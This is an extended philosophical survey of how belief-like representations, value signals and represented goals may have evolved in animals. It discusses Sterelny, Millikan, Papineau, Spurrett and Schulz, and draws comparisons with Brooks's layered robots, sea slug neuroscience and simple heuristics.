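Sterelny also writes that decoupled representation is "nothing but very broad-banded response", but the post objects that an animal could have either without the other. It could choose among many responses by using a separate immediate cue for each, like the animal with a hundred reflexes, or it could draw on memory and general knowledge to make a single yes-or-no decision. This objection seems right. Having many responses is not enough to show decoupling, because the same inner state must help guide several of them.

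### States that describe and direct at once

A hen calls when she finds food, and her chicks come running. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) argues that this call both describes a fact, that there is food here, and directs the chicks to come and eat. If the call leads straight to running, the chicks don't need to form a belief about food, combine it with a desire to eat and work out what to do. The ant's response to oleic acid has the same structure, since detecting the corpse and starting to remove it are a single step.

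Millikan thinks these two-way states are more primitive than beliefs and desires, and not just a belief and a desire joined together. An animal can use a purely descriptive state only if it can combine it with a goal, and a purely directive state only if it can combine it with facts, so both require some capacity for practical inference. Since evolution often turns one multipurpose structure into several specialised ones, Millikan expects separate beliefs and desires to have come later.

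An elaborate inner state can still be a two-way state. Millikan mentions evidence that a bee watching a dance marks the location of the nectar on an inner map. If the bee uses the mark only to fly there and collect the nectar, the mark both describes where the nectar is and directs the bee to it. Decoupling would require the bee to use the mark for something else as well, such as avoiding a place where predators gather to catch nectar-feeders.

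Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that adding the idea to the core claims of teleosemantics, which uses history to explain what states represent, implies that all representations are two-way states, including ordinary beliefs. This would undermine Millikan's contrast between primitive and sophisticated representations. Sterelny's contrast is less vulnerable to the objection because it depends on how many behaviours a state can inform.

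### How much decoupling is enough?

Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, uses the vervet monkey to illustrate a problem with counting behaviours. A monkey with three responses to eagles might distinguish an eagle far away, one in the middle distance and one about to strike, and have a single fixed response to each, rather than having one state for "eagle" that leads to all three responses. Sterelny, who knew of the objection, answers that at least the representation of an eagle as such is not tied to one response. Papineau accepts this but thinks there is a better criterion.

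On Papineau's criterion, a state is decoupled if it leads to different behaviour when combined with different motivational states. For example, an animal that sees a fruit tree climbs it when hungry and rests in its shade when hot, using the same representation of the tree both times. A frog does not seem to share representations between tasks in this way. It uses different visual information to catch prey than to get around obstacles, and damage to its visual system can remove one ability and leave the other.

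This criterion also changes which animals count as having decoupled representations. Sterelny suspects that these representations evolved late, perhaps with the great apes and their ability to keep track of what others know. Papineau expects them to be much more widespread. A rat would have a decoupled representation if it had learned to press a lever at the sound of a bell when hungry and to pull a chain at the same sound when thirsty.

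Christensen (2010) goes further in *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, arguing that decoupled representation as Sterelny defines it fails to capture belief-like states and that, properly understood, it is ubiquitous among multicellular animals. Sterelny's definition covers inner states that track aspects of the world but "do not have the function of controlling particular behaviors" (quoted in Stich 2004, *Some Questions from the Not-So-Hostile World*). Taken literally, that could include a hormone that rises after dark and affects feeding, resting and mating, because it tracks the night without controlling any particular behaviour. Hardly anyone would call such a hormone a belief.

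Sterelny could exclude the hormone by requiring robust tracking, since the hormone responds only to light. But a hormone that responded to both light and temperature would not be much more like a belief. Its effect on each behaviour would still be fixed, whereas a belief's effect depends on what the animal wants. So Christensen's criticism of the definition as worded is fair, and Papineau's criterion partly repairs the definition.

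In his thesis, Walmsley (2022) argues that Sterelny's account needs no major revision. He concedes, however, that it gives few details of how simple control develops into complex control, and that input and output are sometimes less distinct than Sterelny suggests. Keijzer and Arnellos's work on early muscles and nerves supports the second point, because an animal that senses by moving has no clean division between input and output.

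The word "decoupled" is also ambiguous. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* lists Sterelny among writers who require representations to be independent of specific stimulus conditions, but the definition Stich quotes concerns independence from specific responses. A monkey's memory of an eagle it can no longer see is independent of the stimulus, while its perception of an eagle is independent of the response if the monkey can use it in several ways. A represented goal has to be independent in both ways, since it must exist while the outcome is absent and help the animal choose among actions.

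### Evidence for the account

Browne's review opens by quoting the biologist Richard Lewontin, who wrote in 1990 that "we know essentially nothing about the evolution of our cognitive capabilities". Browne agrees that some theories deserve this scepticism. He calls Evolutionary Psychology, which divides the human mind into many specialised problem-solving devices, "evidentially challenged". But he thinks Sterelny's work shows that general scepticism is too pessimistic.

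His reasons are mostly about humans, especially how flexibly they think and how much children learn from the culture around them. These reasons give less support to the general account of how detection systems turn into decoupled representations. The ants, warblers and monkeys show that animals respond to the world in these different ways, but not that deception or a wider range of responses caused the differences. As Spurrett notes, no general prediction follows from transparency or hostility alone. Researchers could test the claim about robust tracking by comparing warbler populations that have long had cuckoos with populations that have not. The claim about decoupling is harder to test, because researchers would have to show that one inner state guides several behaviours.

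### Why drives may be enough

Deceptive cues and a wide range of possible responses select for states that describe the world. In his 2001 book, Sterelny objects that other writers had tacitly assumed that an explanation of either belief or preference would also explain the other. By preferences he means states that represent outcomes in the world and let an animal reason about how to reach them. These are represented goals, whereas Spurrett uses "preferences" to mean rankings of actions.

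Sterelny asks "what use is a utility function?" and thinks that most animals can do without explicitly represented goals. The sensation of thirst can send an animal looking for water, and it is not obvious what the animal would gain by also representing the outcome of having drunk.

His main argument is that signals inside a body are mostly honest. A cuckoo gains when a warbler misjudges an egg, but a kidney gains nothing by misleading the brain about dehydration, because all the parts of an animal depend on the same reproductive success. Dehydration has physical side effects that can serve as signals, and selection then makes these signals clearer and improves the systems that detect them. If needs are transparent, goals lack one of the main selection pressures that favor belief-like states. Spurrett replies that even honest signals can be ambiguous.

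An animal with several needs must also decide which to deal with first. Sterelny suggests that a built-in hierarchy of drives can do this. For example, fear might override thirst, and thirst might override hunger. He cites Brooks, whose robots used layers of simple controllers with little representation.

This seems to conflict with Millikan's view that purely descriptive states are useless without representations of goals. But the animal at the fruit tree shows how Sterelny could be right. Hunger could make it climb and heat could make it rest in the shade, with the same representation of the tree guiding both. Neither drive has to represent the goal of eating fruit or cooling down. Belief-like states need some source of motivation to be useful, but that source could be a drive that doesn't represent a goal.

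### When represented goals might pay

Even so, Sterelny lists conditions under which drives do worse than preferences. One is having many available behaviours. A drive pushes an animal toward a type of behaviour, which is enough if there are only a few ways to meet the need. A hungry ape may be able to pick fruit, dig, beg or steal, and hunger alone doesn't settle which it should do. If the ape represents the outcome it wants, it can compare these actions by whether they would achieve it. He adds that an animal with preferences can cope with changing needs, including needs new to the species, for which no drive has evolved.

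Conflicts between drives are another condition. Sterelny describes drives as winner-take-all: the strongest one determines the action and the others have no effect. Suppose one feeding site offers food worth 10 units, but danger reduces that value by 8, while another offers food worth 8 and danger reduces it by 1. An animal controlled by hunger alone goes to the first site and gains 2 units, while one that considers both food and danger goes to the second and gains 7. Real animals do seem to combine motives. Chimpanzees sometimes suppress their cries while mating, which helps them avoid detection, and sparrows call others to join them before feeding at a site that looks risky.

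The blog post *Drives and Preferences* (2005) finds "an air of stipulation" in the claim that drives must be winner-take-all, and Papineau has a similar doubt. If an animal can eat and watch for predators at the same time, hunger and fear can both affect what it does, and he would expect this in all animals. The example of the two feeding sites also doesn't require represented goals, because an animal could use value signals alone to subtract the danger from the food at each site and go where the result is higher.

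Social rank is a better example. Drinking always involves much the same sensations, but *Drives and Preferences* reports Sterelny's point that the situations in which a primate's status rises share no simple sensory pattern. A rival may step aside, or a powerful ally may come over to groom. A drive would have no consistent sensory pattern to respond to, so the animal has to represent social relations to pursue rank.

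Papineau's discussion of learning suggests that this may be less of a change in motivation than it appears. If an animal regularly passes a landmark on its way to food, it comes to value passing the landmark, and that can reinforce other behaviour even when no food follows. Through this process, called secondary reinforcement and common among birds and mammals, an animal can come to value anything it can recognise. An ape that could recognise high rank might therefore come to value it in the same way. Papineau concludes that apes and humans value more things than other animals because they can represent more things, not because they have a special kind of motivation.

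If Papineau is right, social rank first selects for an animal's ability to represent facts about its social world. It also selects for representing goals if the animal has to choose between very different routes to the same rank, such as fighting a rival and befriending a stronger animal. Valuing high rank once it has been achieved is then not enough, because the animal has to use that outcome to choose a route beforehand.

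Papineau also questions two other contrasts between preferences and drives. Sterelny says that preferences free motivation from immediate feelings of reward, but Papineau cites Elliott, a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who had lost his emotional reactions and could spend half an hour on an everyday choice without deciding. Sterelny also says that preferences aim at changes in the outside world. Papineau replies that the male sex drive does too, since its target is fertilisation and not just a lower level of some hormone. This shows that a drive can have an external outcome as its function, but not that the animal represents that outcome.

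Sterelny calls his answers speculative and writes that "the smart money will not be on their being right". In the 2003 book he concludes that hominids certainly have preferences and that a few other species may have them. He thinks simpler forms of control still produce much behaviour, even in humans.

### Papineau's threshold

Papineau would instead place the important change in how an animal stores its knowledge of what causes what. His evidence comes from experiments by the psychologist Tony Dickinson. Rats that get food by pressing a lever stop pressing if food arrives just as often when they don't press. But if a brief flash comes before each extra delivery, they learn to press, apparently because the flash accounts for that food and the lever accounts for the rest. The rats are sensitive to more than the correlation between pressing and food.

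Sterelny denies that this causal knowledge is decoupled, because the experiments show the rats using it only to press levers. Papineau agrees. He suggests that the rat's knowledge that pressing brings food may be nothing more than its disposition to press when hungry, in which case the rat can't use the knowledge for anything else. He suspects that most animals store most of their causal knowledge this way. Secondary reinforcement lets them chain several pieces of it together, but each piece remains part of a disposition to behave in a certain way.

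On this view, animals cross the threshold when they go from having such dispositions to explicitly representing causal information, which they can combine freely in inference. An animal that represented the general fact that heavy objects break shells could use it both to open a nut and to protect its eggs. Papineau leaves open whether many animals have crossed this threshold or only the recent ancestors of humans.

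Rats plan routes using a hippocampal map, which suggests that some kinds of knowledge became decoupled from particular actions earlier than others. A rat can use the same map to find water or grain, so the map is more than a disposition to turn left. The rat's knowledge of levers may be much more limited. An animal might therefore be able to plan for a represented goal when it has to find its way somewhere, but not when it has to work out how to operate a lever.

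## The view that represented values and goals make decisions cheaper

Sterelny thinks most animals can get by on drives, because the signals inside a body are mostly reliable and an animal would gain little by also representing its goals. Two philosophers answer him by appealing to efficiency. Spurrett holds that an animal with value signals gets more out of its body for the time and energy it uses and the risks it takes. Schulz (2018), in *Efficient Cognition*, holds that representations can reduce the work of making decisions. An animal could have the first gain without the second, since it might choose better only by running a larger brain that uses more energy.

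### One body with many uses

Real animals use the same few body parts for many things, so they often have to choose between uses. A mouth that is carrying food can't make certain calls, and an animal with food on its left and water on its right can turn its mouth toward only one at a time. An animal with separate parts for drinking, putting food in its mouth and scratching its head could have a trigger for each part, and would seldom have to choose between them. But Spurrett points out in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds* that such a body soon runs out of room for parts. Real animals therefore have what Spurrett describes in *Affording Affordances* as an economic problem in quite a strict sense, because they have scarce means with alternative uses.

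His basic claim is that preferences, his word for these value rankings, "enable efficient action selection". An action is any useful deployment of muscles or glands, including keeping still. Action selection is more efficient the more it meets the organism's needs and the fewer resources it uses.

His 2021 argument for this claim has two steps. First, choosing well is hard because actions differ in several benefits and drawbacks at once. A trip to a pool uses energy and time, exposes the animal to predators and keeps it from doing other things. It may bring water, food and a mate, or none of these. Second, a system of values can deal with this difficulty if its rankings change with the animal's needs and surroundings. The ranking has to be a real state inside the animal. Economists sometimes infer preferences from consistent choices alone, but an animal could choose consistently without ranking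 anything.

Spurrett's refined claim adds four conditions. First, the animal's capacities must have alternative uses. A car's airbag has only one use, so an accelerometer can trigger it without comparing options. Second, the environment must not be what Sterelny calls transparent, because a fixed response is enough where one cue reliably shows the best thing to do. Third, the benefits of the machinery must outweigh its drawbacks. Fourth, selection must be able to produce the design by modifying what the animals already have.

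Spurrett suggests that selection might have started with the motor circuits that prevent contradictory movements, such as turning the eyes up and down at the same time. The physiologist Charles Sherrington called these circuits final common paths. Possible movements already compete in them, so a small change that let expected reward strengthen one competitor would produce a simple value signal. He finds a hint of this history in nematode worms. Dopamine, a chemical involved in reward learning in many animals, affects how these worms move, although they apparently can't learn from reward. The hint is weak because living nematodes are not the ancestors of animals that learn from reward.

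### What a fixed ranking gives up

Sterelny's alternative is a built-in hierarchy in which one drive overrides another. Spurrett objects that an animal with a fixed hierarchy misses benefits it could have had. For example, a hormone keeps a sea slug from eating its own eggs by stopping its mouth from moving, so a slug that lays its eggs beside other food can't eat that food either.

The same loss occurs whenever one need strictly outranks another. Suppose thirst always overrides hunger in an animal. If the animal is slightly thirsty, so that a drink is worth 1 unit to it, and it finds a carcass worth 10, it will still walk past the carcass to the pool. No amount of food could change its decision. The size of the loss depends on how often small needs compete with large opportunities, so a slug that rarely meets food while laying eggs loses very little.

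Spurrett accepts that many animals simplify their choices by switching between modes, such as foraging, defending a territory and competing for mates. A defender of hierarchies could raise this point, but he thinks values are still useful within a mode. Brooding herring gulls, for example, prefer some eggs to others based on size, shape, position, colour and texture. Switching modes also has advantages and disadvantages. Very hungry animals often keep feeding at a level of danger that would drive off well-fed ones, so the switch from feeding to fleeing seems to depend on how much the animal needs the food.

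### Reading a body from inside

Spurrett also disputes the premise that needs are easy to detect. Even an honest signal can mislead, as with artificial sweeteners. It can also be ambiguous. A salt receptor's response depends on the amount of sodium already in the body as well as the amount in the food, so the same signal can have different causes.

It is even harder to register whether the body as a whole is too cold, because the brain has to combine signals from different types of receptor spread unevenly over the skin. The human nose has about eight cold receptors for each warm one, the cheeks and chin have about four, and the lips have almost no cold receptors. An animal's genes can also have conflicting interests, and almost any large organism hosts others that might gain by manipulating its signals.

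These examples show that an animal may need robust tracking to monitor its own needs, but not that it needs values. It could combine signals from all over its skin and still feed them into a simple drive to seek warmth.

Spurrett's 2015 argument avoids this gap because it holds even if every internal signal is perfect. Needs usually have several remedies. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer. A dehydrated one can drink or eat, since almost all food contains some water. Exact information about the need doesn't determine which remedy to use, and the remedies differ in how much energy and time they take and how dangerous they are. So the animal can benefit from comparing the likely returns of different actions.

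Spurrett's disagreement with Sterelny may be partly about words. Spurrett thinks a drive already does the same general job as a preference if it represents how strong a need is and helps to set priorities. They still disagree about whether a fixed order among drives is good enough.

### A common scale

An animal choosing between a drink and a meal has to weigh different things against each other. Sometimes it is short of calories, sometimes of water or a particular nutrient, and sometimes of time. People who aren't poor, for example, are more likely to be short of time than money when they buy groceries. Models of foraging often use calories as the unit of comparison. Because the scarcest resource changes, Spurrett concludes that preferences have to use a more abstract unit, which economists call utility and neuroscientists often call a common currency.

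Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover tested whether rats can make such comparisons. They let rats choose between two levers, one that delivered a train of electrical pulses to the brain and one that delivered sugar solution. They varied the length of the trains and the amount of sugar, and in some trials one lever gave both rewards. The rats made fine trade-offs between the rewards. Whether they worked a lever depended on what the other lever offered, even when one lever gave both rewards.

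Shizgal and Conover concluded that orderly choice of this kind requires the brain to represent the utility of all competing resources on a single dimension. Spurrett claims only that a common scale is one way to do it, which is safer because a rat could in principle store a separate exchange rate for each pair of rewards. With ten kinds of reward, it would need 45 exchange rates but only ten values on a common scale. Separate rates could also make its preferences circular, so that it preferred pulses to sugar, sugar to water and water to pulses.

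More direct evidence comes from the monkey recordings in which neural activity for an eye movement toward a target varied with the target's reward. Platt and Glimcher rewarded their monkeys with juice, and Dorris and Glimcher had theirs play a strategic game for water. In both experiments, the activity tracked expected return. Klein, Deaner and Platt later found that activity in neurons of this sort reflected the value of social rewards as well as drinks.

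Spurrett uses the monkeys to argue against roboticists who hold that the world can serve as its own best model. A monkey can locate a target by the light coming from it, but nothing in the scene shows how much a thirsty monkey would gain by looking there. The value signal also adds very little to the motor circuit, so it doesn't create the bottleneck that critics of detailed world models worry about.

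A survey by Levy and Glimcher found that in humans, activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region, rose with money, including delayed and uncertain sums. It also found consistent correlations for food, drink, pain, social reputation and consumer goods. All of this evidence is correlational, and the monkeys had only a few trained options. It makes a common scale plausible for a wide range of choices, but it doesn't show that one scale covers everything an animal might do.

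### How patchy real values are

Without its conditions, the efficiency argument predicts that animals will rank every option completely and consistently. Spurrett concedes that no animal does this, and gives several reasons.

Nervous systems save capacity by encoding quantities relative to a shifting baseline instead of in absolute terms. Suppose a brain encodes each option's value as a share of the total on offer. Two foods worth 10 and 8 then get signals of 0.56 and 0.44, a difference of 0.11 before rounding. If a third food worth 6 appears, the signals fall to 0.42 and 0.33, and the difference shrinks to 0.08. Adding the worst food makes the better two harder to tell apart, so a noisy brain will confuse them more often. Spurrett reports that poor options have this effect on real choices. Relative coding of delays may also explain why many animals switch their preference between a small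 early reward and a larger late one as time passes.

Animals also group their options. An animal might choose between foraging and resting before comparing particular foods, or flee whenever danger passes a threshold. An omnivore with an otherwise simple life could rank foods in detail and have only crude rules for everything else. Some behaviour involves no comparison, such as the first movements dependent infants make to feed. Value signals are probably spread around the brain in several copies, which can disagree. For example, someone who has given up a drug may still find their attention drawn to signs of it.

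The refined claim's conditions allow for all this, since each improvement in accuracy takes resources. But they also make the claim easy to defend after the fact. Nobody has measured how much of an omnivore's resources a value system uses, so the theory can't yet predict how far down the list of activities the animal's rankings should go.

### Fewer rules for the same behaviour

Schulz makes a different objection to Godfrey-Smith and Sterelny. He reads them as explaining beliefs and desires by a flexibility that reflexes lack. In *The adaptive importance of cognitive efficiency* (2010), his first paper on the subject, he argues that an animal driven by reflexes can be just as flexible if it has enough of them. He concludes that the benefit of beliefs and desires must lie in doing "the same things better", with less cognitive labour.

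Schulz, in *Foundations of the Investigation of the Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, counts a decision as representational if it depends on mental states downstream from perception. These states can be cognitive representations, which are about the state of the world, or conative representations, which are about what the organism is to do. An animal can have either kind without the other. Using a conative representation means consulting an explicitly encoded rule for behaviour.

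His popular example, quoted in ArtsJournal's *It’s Really Weird, Evolutionarily Speaking, That Humans Make Mental Representations*, is an organism with something moving fast toward it. The organism could store separate dispositions to step aside from a red bicycle, a blue motorcycle and so on, or it could represent a large object approaching fast and respond to that.

How much this saves depends on how the cues combine. Suppose an animal hides whenever it sees, smells or hears a predator. Without representing the predator, it needs three links, one from each cue to hiding. If it has an internal state that represents the predator, it needs four, one from each cue to that state and one from the state to hiding. This shortens the list of responses but adds a link. The animal gains only when something changes. For example, if hiding stops working, it has to alter one link instead of three.

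The saving is larger when a response depends on several things at once. Schulz, in *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, describes an ape deciding whether to accept an offer to join a coalition. Suppose it can perceive that a coalition is attractive in six ways and that it has received an offer in five. An ape with only reflexes needs 30 links, one for each combination. An ape with one state for "attractive coalition" and another for "offer" needs six links to the first, five to the second and one rule to accept when both are active, 12 in total.

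Conative representation lets an organism calculate its response instead of looking it up in a list. Suppose a lizard flees when a predator's distance is less than twice its own distance from its burrow. If it distinguishes ten distances for each, a table of responses needs 100 entries, while the explicit rule takes one line. If faster predators arrive and the lizard needs to flee at three times the distance, it has to change one number in the rule, rather than ten entries in the table. The rule can be shorter than the table only because the right responses follow a pattern. According to *The Evolution of Conative Representational Decision Making*, a chapter of Schulz's book, the benefit of conative representation comes from patterns in how the organism reacts, while the benefit of cognitive representation comes from patterns in the states of the world.

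Schulz admits that decisions of this kind tend to be slower than reflexes and to take more attention. He therefore expects them to evolve where good behaviour can't depend on just a few perceptual states, where the animal can work out its response fairly easily and where conditions change often. The ape's choice of coalition meets all three requirements. Offers come in many forms and membership changes, but the ape can often take its time and consider only a few things, such as the coalition's size and its own rank.

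### Twenty situations and ten needs

A larger invented example combines the two arguments. An animal distinguishes 20 situations and has 10 needs, only one of which is pressing at a time. If each pair of situation and need has its own response, the animal stores 20 × 10 = 200 direct rules. Alternatively, it can have 20 states for situations, 10 for needs and a procedure that combines them. An eleventh need would add 20 rules to the first design but only one state to the second.

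The procedure also has to draw on some knowledge of what to do. If four actions are possible in each situation and the animal stores the outcome of each, it needs 80 facts, plus 10 more for which outcome meets which need. Together with the 30 states, this comes to 120 items, still fewer than the 200 in the direct list. With 12 actions in each situation, the facts alone would number 250, more than the direct list. So a wide choice of actions, which Sterelny counts in favour of represented goals, can make them require more storage than the direct list unless the facts themselves follow patterns.

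Direct rules do much worse when several needs can be pressing at once. If each of the 10 needs is either pressing or not, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and a separate rule for each combination in each situation makes 20,480. A common scale of value avoids this growth. The animal stores how much each action does for each need in each situation, multiplies each amount by the strength of the need and adds up the results:

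value of an action = Σ (strength of need × expected return for that need).

With four actions, this takes 20 × 4 × 10 = 800 stored amounts. The animal then performs the action with the highest total. It could need thousands fewer rules without representing any outcome, since each stored amount represents only how much an action can be expected to help.

### What a count of rules leaves out

Counting rules is a rough way to measure effort. Schulz's *Efficient Cognition* compares an organism that has 16 behavioural dispositions "to store and consider" to one that needs only eight because it uses representations. Drayson, reviewing the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, replies that an organism made of reflexes doesn't store or consider its dispositions, which are just the way it is wired. The wiring uses energy, but it isn't clear how to compare that energy with the effort of retrieving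 and combining representations. For the same reason, it's unclear why changing a reflex should take attention or concentration, as Schulz assumes.

Drayson also asks how to define efficiency. Psychologists sometimes subtract effort from performance and sometimes divide performance by effort, and the choice can change which animal counts as more efficient. Suppose an animal with representations scores 10 for performance and 4 for effort, while one with reflexes scores 6 and 2. The animal with representations is more efficient by subtraction (6 to 4), but the one with reflexes is more efficient by division (3 to 2.5). The relevant measure for natural selection would be the effect on reproduction, which neither count of rules provides.

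Schulz also argues that streamlined decisions go with streamlined brains, which take less energy to maintain. His main example is the pruning of neural connections during development. Drayson replies that losing connections is efficient only if the loss in performance doesn't outweigh the energy saved, and that Schulz's evidence linking the two kinds of streamlining is correlational. Schulz suggests that an animal could spend the saved energy on a larger body, but a larger body is an advantage only where there is enough food for it.

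Bill Skaggs, commenting on Schulz's post, raised another doubt, about whether the benefit is efficiency at all. He pointed to the daily rhythms found in nearly all living things, in which levels of certain molecules represent the time of day. Passing shade can interrupt the light but hardly affects the molecules, so perhaps the earliest representations evolved because they were more reliable than direct cues. Schulz answered that some of these rhythms may count as representations on his definition, and that others are internal clocks that trigger reflexes. His answer addresses how to classify the rhythms, but reliability could still explain why they evolved.

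Shannon Spaulding asked whether some decisions are possible only for an animal that can represent its options. Schulz agreed that some causal decisions are hard to make by reflex. An animal that represents A as the cause of both B and C can see at once that changing C won't produce B. He thinks a fast enough learner could mimic this choice, and he allows that representation may have benefits besides efficiency. His concession about causal decisions matters for goals because an animal that could use its causal knowledge this way would not have to try every action before choosing one.

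### From values and rules to goals

Spurrett's value signals can work without represented goals, as in reinforcement learning systems that have no world model. Such a system can start with arbitrary values and correct them using the difference between expected and actual reward. If it expects a reward of 4 from turning left and receives 10, the error is 6, and a learning rate of one tenth raises the value to 4.6. The error can also include the value of the next situation, so early steps gain value from later ones without any map of where each step leads. Under standard restrictions, such systems can approach the best possible policy.

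Some real neurons seem to compute a similar error. Dopamine neurons fire at their usual rate when an expected reward arrives, but respond strongly to an unexpected sign that a reward is coming. Spurrett concludes that values could have evolved before belief-like states. He warns that the comparison needs care, because programmers often solve perceptual problems for these systems in advance. For example, a program that learns chess receives the exact position of every piece, so it doesn't have to tell a bishop from a pawn by sight.

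Schulz's definition of a conative representation requires only an explicit rule about what to do, though his account of desire appears to go further and the review describes these representations as representations of the organism's goals. The lizard's rule for fleeing meets the definition without mentioning an outcome such as safety or reaching the burrow. *The benefits of rule following* (2013) likewise treats desires as explicit statements of what the organism ought to do, which save it from memorising many links between states of the world and actions. An animal could follow such a rule without being able to tell whether a new action would serve the same end.

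A represented goal, such as "do whatever leads to water", is an especially compact rule of this type. It saves storage only if the animal can work out what leads to water, so the efficiency argument applies to goals when the animal has a world model, which it may already use for other purposes. Suppose five routes lead to a pool and the pool dries up. An animal with only learned values has to lower the value of each route, mostly by walking it, while an animal that represents the pool as the destination of all five can simply record that the pool is dry. Schulz's point that rules are easy to adjust thus extends to outcomes.

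Spurrett describes planning in much the same way, as simulating where actions lead and evaluating the results using the animal's existing sensitivity to reward. Planning therefore needs a world model to predict outcomes as well as a value signal to evaluate them, so Spurrett's case for value signals explains only part of what a goal requires. He also thinks that planning is incomplete even in humans and rare in other animals.

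Planning also reintroduces the disadvantages that Schulz admits. With four actions available at each step, an animal planning three steps ahead has 64 possible sequences to consider, while an animal with stored values has only four numbers to compare. An ape may have time to consider some of those sequences before it joins a coalition, but a rat that has just seen a hawk does better to compare the four numbers or rely on a reflex.

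## The view that fixed mechanisms are usually enough

Selection will seldom favour represented goals if most of an animal's decisions are more like a rat's escape from a hawk than an ape's choice of coalition. Fixed mechanisms are fast, and a few of them together can do a great deal. The best-known demonstration is the series of robots that Rodney Brooks began building at MIT in 1984, which had no reasoning system and no central description of the world.

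### Robots without a central model

Earlier robots had worked differently. Shakey, which the research institute SRI developed in the late 1960s and early 1970s, used a camera to add to a description of its surroundings, and a planning program used that description to work out a sequence of actions. Brooks argues that Shakey succeeded only because its engineers kept the surroundings simple. The rooms were bare except for large painted blocks and wedges, and dark baseboards made the edges of the floor easy to see. In the 1980s, engineers tried to make a driverless vehicle build a three-dimensional model of the road ahead and plan a path along it, but the models were often badly wrong. Two teams succeeded after they dropped the models and had their vehicles steer to stay on whatever looked like road in the camera image.

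Brooks builds his robots in layers. Each layer links sensors to motors and produces one kind of behaviour, and all the layers run at once. In his first robot, Allen, one layer used sonar to avoid obstacles. A second layer chose a place and headed for it, and could ignore obstacles because the first layer was still avoiding them. If two layers send conflicting commands to a motor, one can override the other according to a fixed priority.

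Herbert, a later robot from the same laboratory, wandered through offices looking for soda cans and brought them back to where it had started. It stored no information for longer than three seconds, and its behaviours exchanged no messages. The can-finding behaviour turned the robot until its arm lined up with a can. The arm's behaviours monitored the wheels and began moving the arm when the wheels stopped. The hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between the fingers. Herbert then found its way back using rules such as turning left after going south through a door. It used one set of rules when its fingers were apart and another when they were holding something.

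The robot Herbert shows what Brooks means by using the world as its own model. Herbert didn't have to store whether it was holding a can, because it could check its fingers. It also coped well with surprises. If a person handed it a can, the hand closed and the arm retracted as usual. Herbert didn't build maps or plan paths, though it seemed to do both.

*Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review of Brooks's work, quotes him as allowing partial models of the world but rejecting "explicit representations of goals within the machine", though he is sometimes taken to reject every kind of representation. One of his own examples makes his rejection of explicit goals harder to accept. Maja Matarić's robot Toto, from his laboratory, built a map in which each landmark had its own small circuit. To send Toto to a landmark, a higher layer activated that landmark's circuit. The activation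 spread between neighbouring circuits until it reached the one for Toto's current position, where it indicated the direction of the shortest route.

Toto has a represented goal in the sense used above, even though the goal is just activity in one part of its map. The active circuit stands for a place that Toto hasn't reached, and activating a different circuit sends Toto somewhere else using the same map. So although Brooks says that systems like Toto can have plans and goals without any central representation, his robots are stronger evidence against detailed central models than against represented goals.

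He also argues from evolution that perception and movement in a changing world are the basis for everything else, because they took much longer to evolve than the activities people usually call intelligent. This may explain why represented goals evolved late, if they did, but it doesn't show how useful such goals are to an animal that can already see and move well.

### The delay in consulting a model

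A robot with a central model has to update and consult the model after each observation before it can act. If this takes two seconds and the robot travels at one metre per second, it will have moved two metres before it responds to an observation, and someone may have stepped in front of it in the meantime. This worry is often called the representational bottleneck. Spurrett traces the phrase to Andy Clark's 1997 discussion of Brooks, though many writers attribute it to Brooks himself.

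This worry mostly doesn't apply to value signals, because they can add very little to a circuit that already controls a movement, as in the monkeys' eye movements. It applies more to represented goals, since an animal that chooses actions by where they lead needs a world model and time to use it. However, the animal can do some of this work in advance. While a rat rests, its place cells fire in sequences that correspond to possible routes, and Toto's map has a direction ready when the robot arrives at a landmark. The delay is most serious when an animal has to make a new plan while being chased.

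### The sea slug's hierarchy

The biological counterpart of an overriding layer is the hormone that keeps a sea slug from eating its own eggs. Stuart (1978) injected seven starved sea slugs of the genus *Aplysia* with a crude extract containing such a hormone. They stopped eating algae after about 17 minutes, and their eggs first appeared after about 29, so they can't have stopped in response to the eggs. The extract also contained other substances, so the experiment doesn't isolate the hormone's effect.

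Early research on another sea slug, *Pleurobranchaea*, suggested that its behaviours formed a whole hierarchy of this kind. According to *Decision Making and Behavioral Choice during Predator Avoidance*, this research found that a feeding slug didn't withdraw when touched, and that escape swimming took precedence over feeding. Two neurons that the slug needs for escape swimming also inhibit feeding, so it can put escape first without having to compare the value of eating with the danger of staying.

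Later experiments found that the slug does make some comparisons. According to *A Core Circuit Module for Cost/Benefit Decision*, a very hungry *Pleurobranchaea* will attack even mildly noxious things such as acidic seawater, while a full one avoids food. A partly full slug may avoid a weak food stimulus and attack a stronger one. A fixed order between feeding and avoidance can't produce this pattern, because the slug's choice depends on its hunger and the strength of the stimulus. Always putting one behaviour first also doesn't help an animal choose between options of similar value, and it can make the animal give up a large benefit for a small one.

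The machinery behind these decisions is simple. Hirayama, Moroz and colleagues (2014), in *Neuromodulatory Control of a Goal-Directed Decision*, gave slugs serotonin, a chemical that promotes arousal and feeding in this species. This made them readier to feed, and many turned toward a chemical stimulus they would otherwise have avoided. The switch also occurred in nervous systems removed from the body. When the researchers stimulated a sensory nerve on one side, serotonin changed the motor commands from a turn away from that side to a turn toward it.

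*Implementing Goal-Directed Foraging Decisions of a Simpler Nervous System in Simulation* uses a simulation called Cyberslug to test whether such a switch could guide foraging. The virtual slug combines what it senses, how hungry it is and what it has learned about its prey into a single state of appetite, which determines whether it turns toward a stimulus or away. Separate signals track where the stimulus is. The virtual slug reproduces the real slug's choices and meets standard criteria for efficient foraging.

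So the slug, which served as a model of fixed priorities, has something like a value signal, though a very sparse one. This supports Spurrett's argument that overriding isn't enough. It isn't evidence that the slug represents goals, despite the words "goal-directed" in both titles, because the slug reacts to a stimulus that is already present and nothing in the circuit has to represent the meal that might follow.

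### Catching a ball without predicting where it lands

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd argue that people and animals can often do well with simple heuristics, rules that use little information and work because they suit a particular environment. A good example is a rule for catching a ball, which Seth describes from a 1996 study of cricketers by McLeod and Dienes. The fielder watches the ball and runs so that the tangent of the angle of gaze above the horizontal rises at a constant rate. A fielder who keeps this up will meet the ball before it reaches the ground. This is much simpler than estimating the ball's speed and angle, calculating where it will land and running there.

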